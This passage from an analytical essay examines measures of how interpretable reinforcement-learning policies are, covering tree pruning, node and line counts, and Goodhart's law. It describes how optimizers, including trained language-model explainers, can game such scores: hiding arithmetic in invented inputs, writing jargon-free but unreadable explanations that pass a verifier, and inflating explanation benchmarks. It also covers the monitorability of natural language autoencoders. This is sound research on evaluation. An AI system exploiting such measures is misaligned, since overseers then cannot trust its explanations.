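The reward doesn't fall steadily as the tree is pruned. The tree with 32 leaves did far better than the one with 121, so stopping at the first large drop in reward would have kept a bigger and worse tree. The 32-leaf tree also reaches 200 points, the score at which the task counts as solved, while the smallest tree, with 29 leaves, falls short.

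Some of the variation is noise. The standard deviation of rewards between runs was about 90 to 160 points, so even an average over 100 runs would be uncertain by roughly 9 to 16 points. That could explain the difference in reward between the trees with 33 and 32 leaves, but not the larger difference between those with 121 and 32.

Checking the average reward also does little to protect performance in rare situations. If a cut makes the lander crash in one extra run out of 50, and each crash lowers that run's reward by 300 points, the average falls by only 6 points, so the method would accept the cut with Δ at 12. The nodes that handle emergencies are probably among the least visited, which makes them early candidates for removal.

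The paper acknowledges that people could find a larger tree more readable if its inputs are easier to understand, and it leaves tests with people to future work. The pruning record shows how each cut changed the reward, but it is not known whether any of the cuts made the tree easier to read.

### When a search targets the measure

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that a valid score can stop being valid once people build systems to maximize it, which is a case of Goodhart's law. The evidence that the score was valid came from systems that nobody had designed around it, and the new systems may be different.

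Node count is easy to exploit if the search can use oblique tests. Policy B's choice between left and right takes 31 nodes in the staircase version but only three with a single oblique test. A search for fewer nodes would select the oblique test, although a person would probably take much longer to work it out by hand. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that oblique tests are especially hard to interpret when they give weight to many inputs.

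A more complicated test isn't always worse, though. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a cruise control that must never hit the car in front and should preferably stay close to it. The original controller was a 300,000-line table of every safe action in each state. A standard method turned it into a tree with 987 nodes. Keeping just one safe action per state cut the tree to three nodes, but the car then only slowed down to its minimum speed. The researchers' preferred tree has 11 nodes, keeps all the safe actions and uses tests based on the equations of motion. It was clear enough that they found a bug in the original model. Node count ranks the useless three-node tree first, and it can't distinguish a test that means something to an engineer from a weighted sum with arbitrary coefficients.

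Line count has a similar weakness if the search can invent its own inputs. Suppose it defines z as 39.067 × velocity − 1.732 × position, and writes this policy:

- if z is below 0.521, push left; otherwise push right.

This is policy B without the option of doing nothing. It has the same number of lines, constants and symbols as policy A, and the same syntax depth, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead volume. All the arithmetic has moved into the definition of z, which the counts leave out. A search that rewards short programs would favor moving more and more of the policy into the inputs, until they contained most of it.

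Simulated readers can fail differently. Bashir and colleagues warn against using LINT, their explain-and-rebuild score, as an objective, because the system could learn to ignore the restrictions on its explanations. Their verifier checks only for programming jargon and keywords. An explainer could describe each of the MountainCar network's 75 units in a sentence without jargon, such as "multiply the position by 0.3, take away twice the velocity, and use zero if the result is negative", though many of the sentences would be very long. The reconstructor could then rebuild the network exactly, and a policy that nobody can read would get a perfect score.

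Nobody appears to have trained policies on LINT, but researchers have used the same idea to train explanations of language models. A natural language autoencoder has one model that describes another model's internal activity in words and a second that rebuilds the activity from the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether these descriptions became more useful as training improved the rebuilding. Results on all the tests improved in the first 100 rounds. Over the next 400, the rebuilding continued to improve, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying the method behind a mathematical answer and the period in which a book was written. Results on the other tests levelled off or kept improving.

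Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaced information useful to people with information useful for rebuilding. In the extreme, a description could repeat the original text. They also tried rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they limited it to a short final phase.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which explanations were specific enough to identify the right pattern of activity among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that rebuilding the activity had worked, not that the explanations were good.

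Developers can even raise a score without changing anything a user would see. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) studied scores for explanations that highlight the important words in a text. The scores depend on how a model reacts to the highlighted words alone and to the text without them. These fragments don't look like normal text, so the researchers could make the model treat them differently. The scores rose dramatically, while the model's predictions and explanations for ordinary test inputs stayed the same.

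### When a crude measure is good enough

An imperfect measure can still improve a choice. Suppose a researcher picks the best of 1,000 policies by a measure that has a correlation of 0.5 with human understanding, and both follow a bell curve. On average, the chosen policy will be about 1.6 standard deviations easier to understand than a typical one. With a perfect measure, the gain would be about 3.2 standard deviations, twice as much.

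This depends on extreme errors in the measure being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that optimizing a proxy does little harm when its errors follow a bell curve, but can do a lot when extreme errors are more common. If the measure is line count, a four-line program that loads a neural network from a file is an extreme error. In a search over arbitrary programs, one such program could score better than every candidate that doesn't exploit the measure. Restricting the search to ordinary trees built from a fixed list of inputs rules out this trick and the ones with z and oblique tests.

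A crude measure is therefore easiest to justify when the class and inputs are fixed and the differences are large, such as 32 leaves versus 1,024. Lage and colleagues found some support for simple measures when they used people's response times to search for readable trees. By the end of the search, people were about as fast with the trees it found as with those that scored best on the computed measures.

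Small trees have also helped researchers find faults. Marton and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with lava in it, and it solved the task every time. When they read its tree, they saw that it had only learned to follow a wall and avoid lava, not to look for the goal. It got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava, and training it on varied layouts fixed the problem. These readers were experts examining their own system, but a neural network with the same fault would also have passed the original test, and it would have had no readable rules in which to find the fault.

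Their results also show the risk of choosing a policy by size alone. Their trees averaged about 50 nodes, while a competing method's averaged 16.5. But on CartPole, where the maximum score is 500, their method scored 500 and the smaller trees scored only 128.

Size is probably safer as a limit than as a target. Under a cap of 16 leaves, as in Vos and Verwer's main comparison, a policy with 12 leaves scores no better for being smaller, so the search is less likely to sacrifice clarity or reward for a difference that may not matter to anyone. Researchers could then show people several of the best policies under the cap and keep the one those people handle best.
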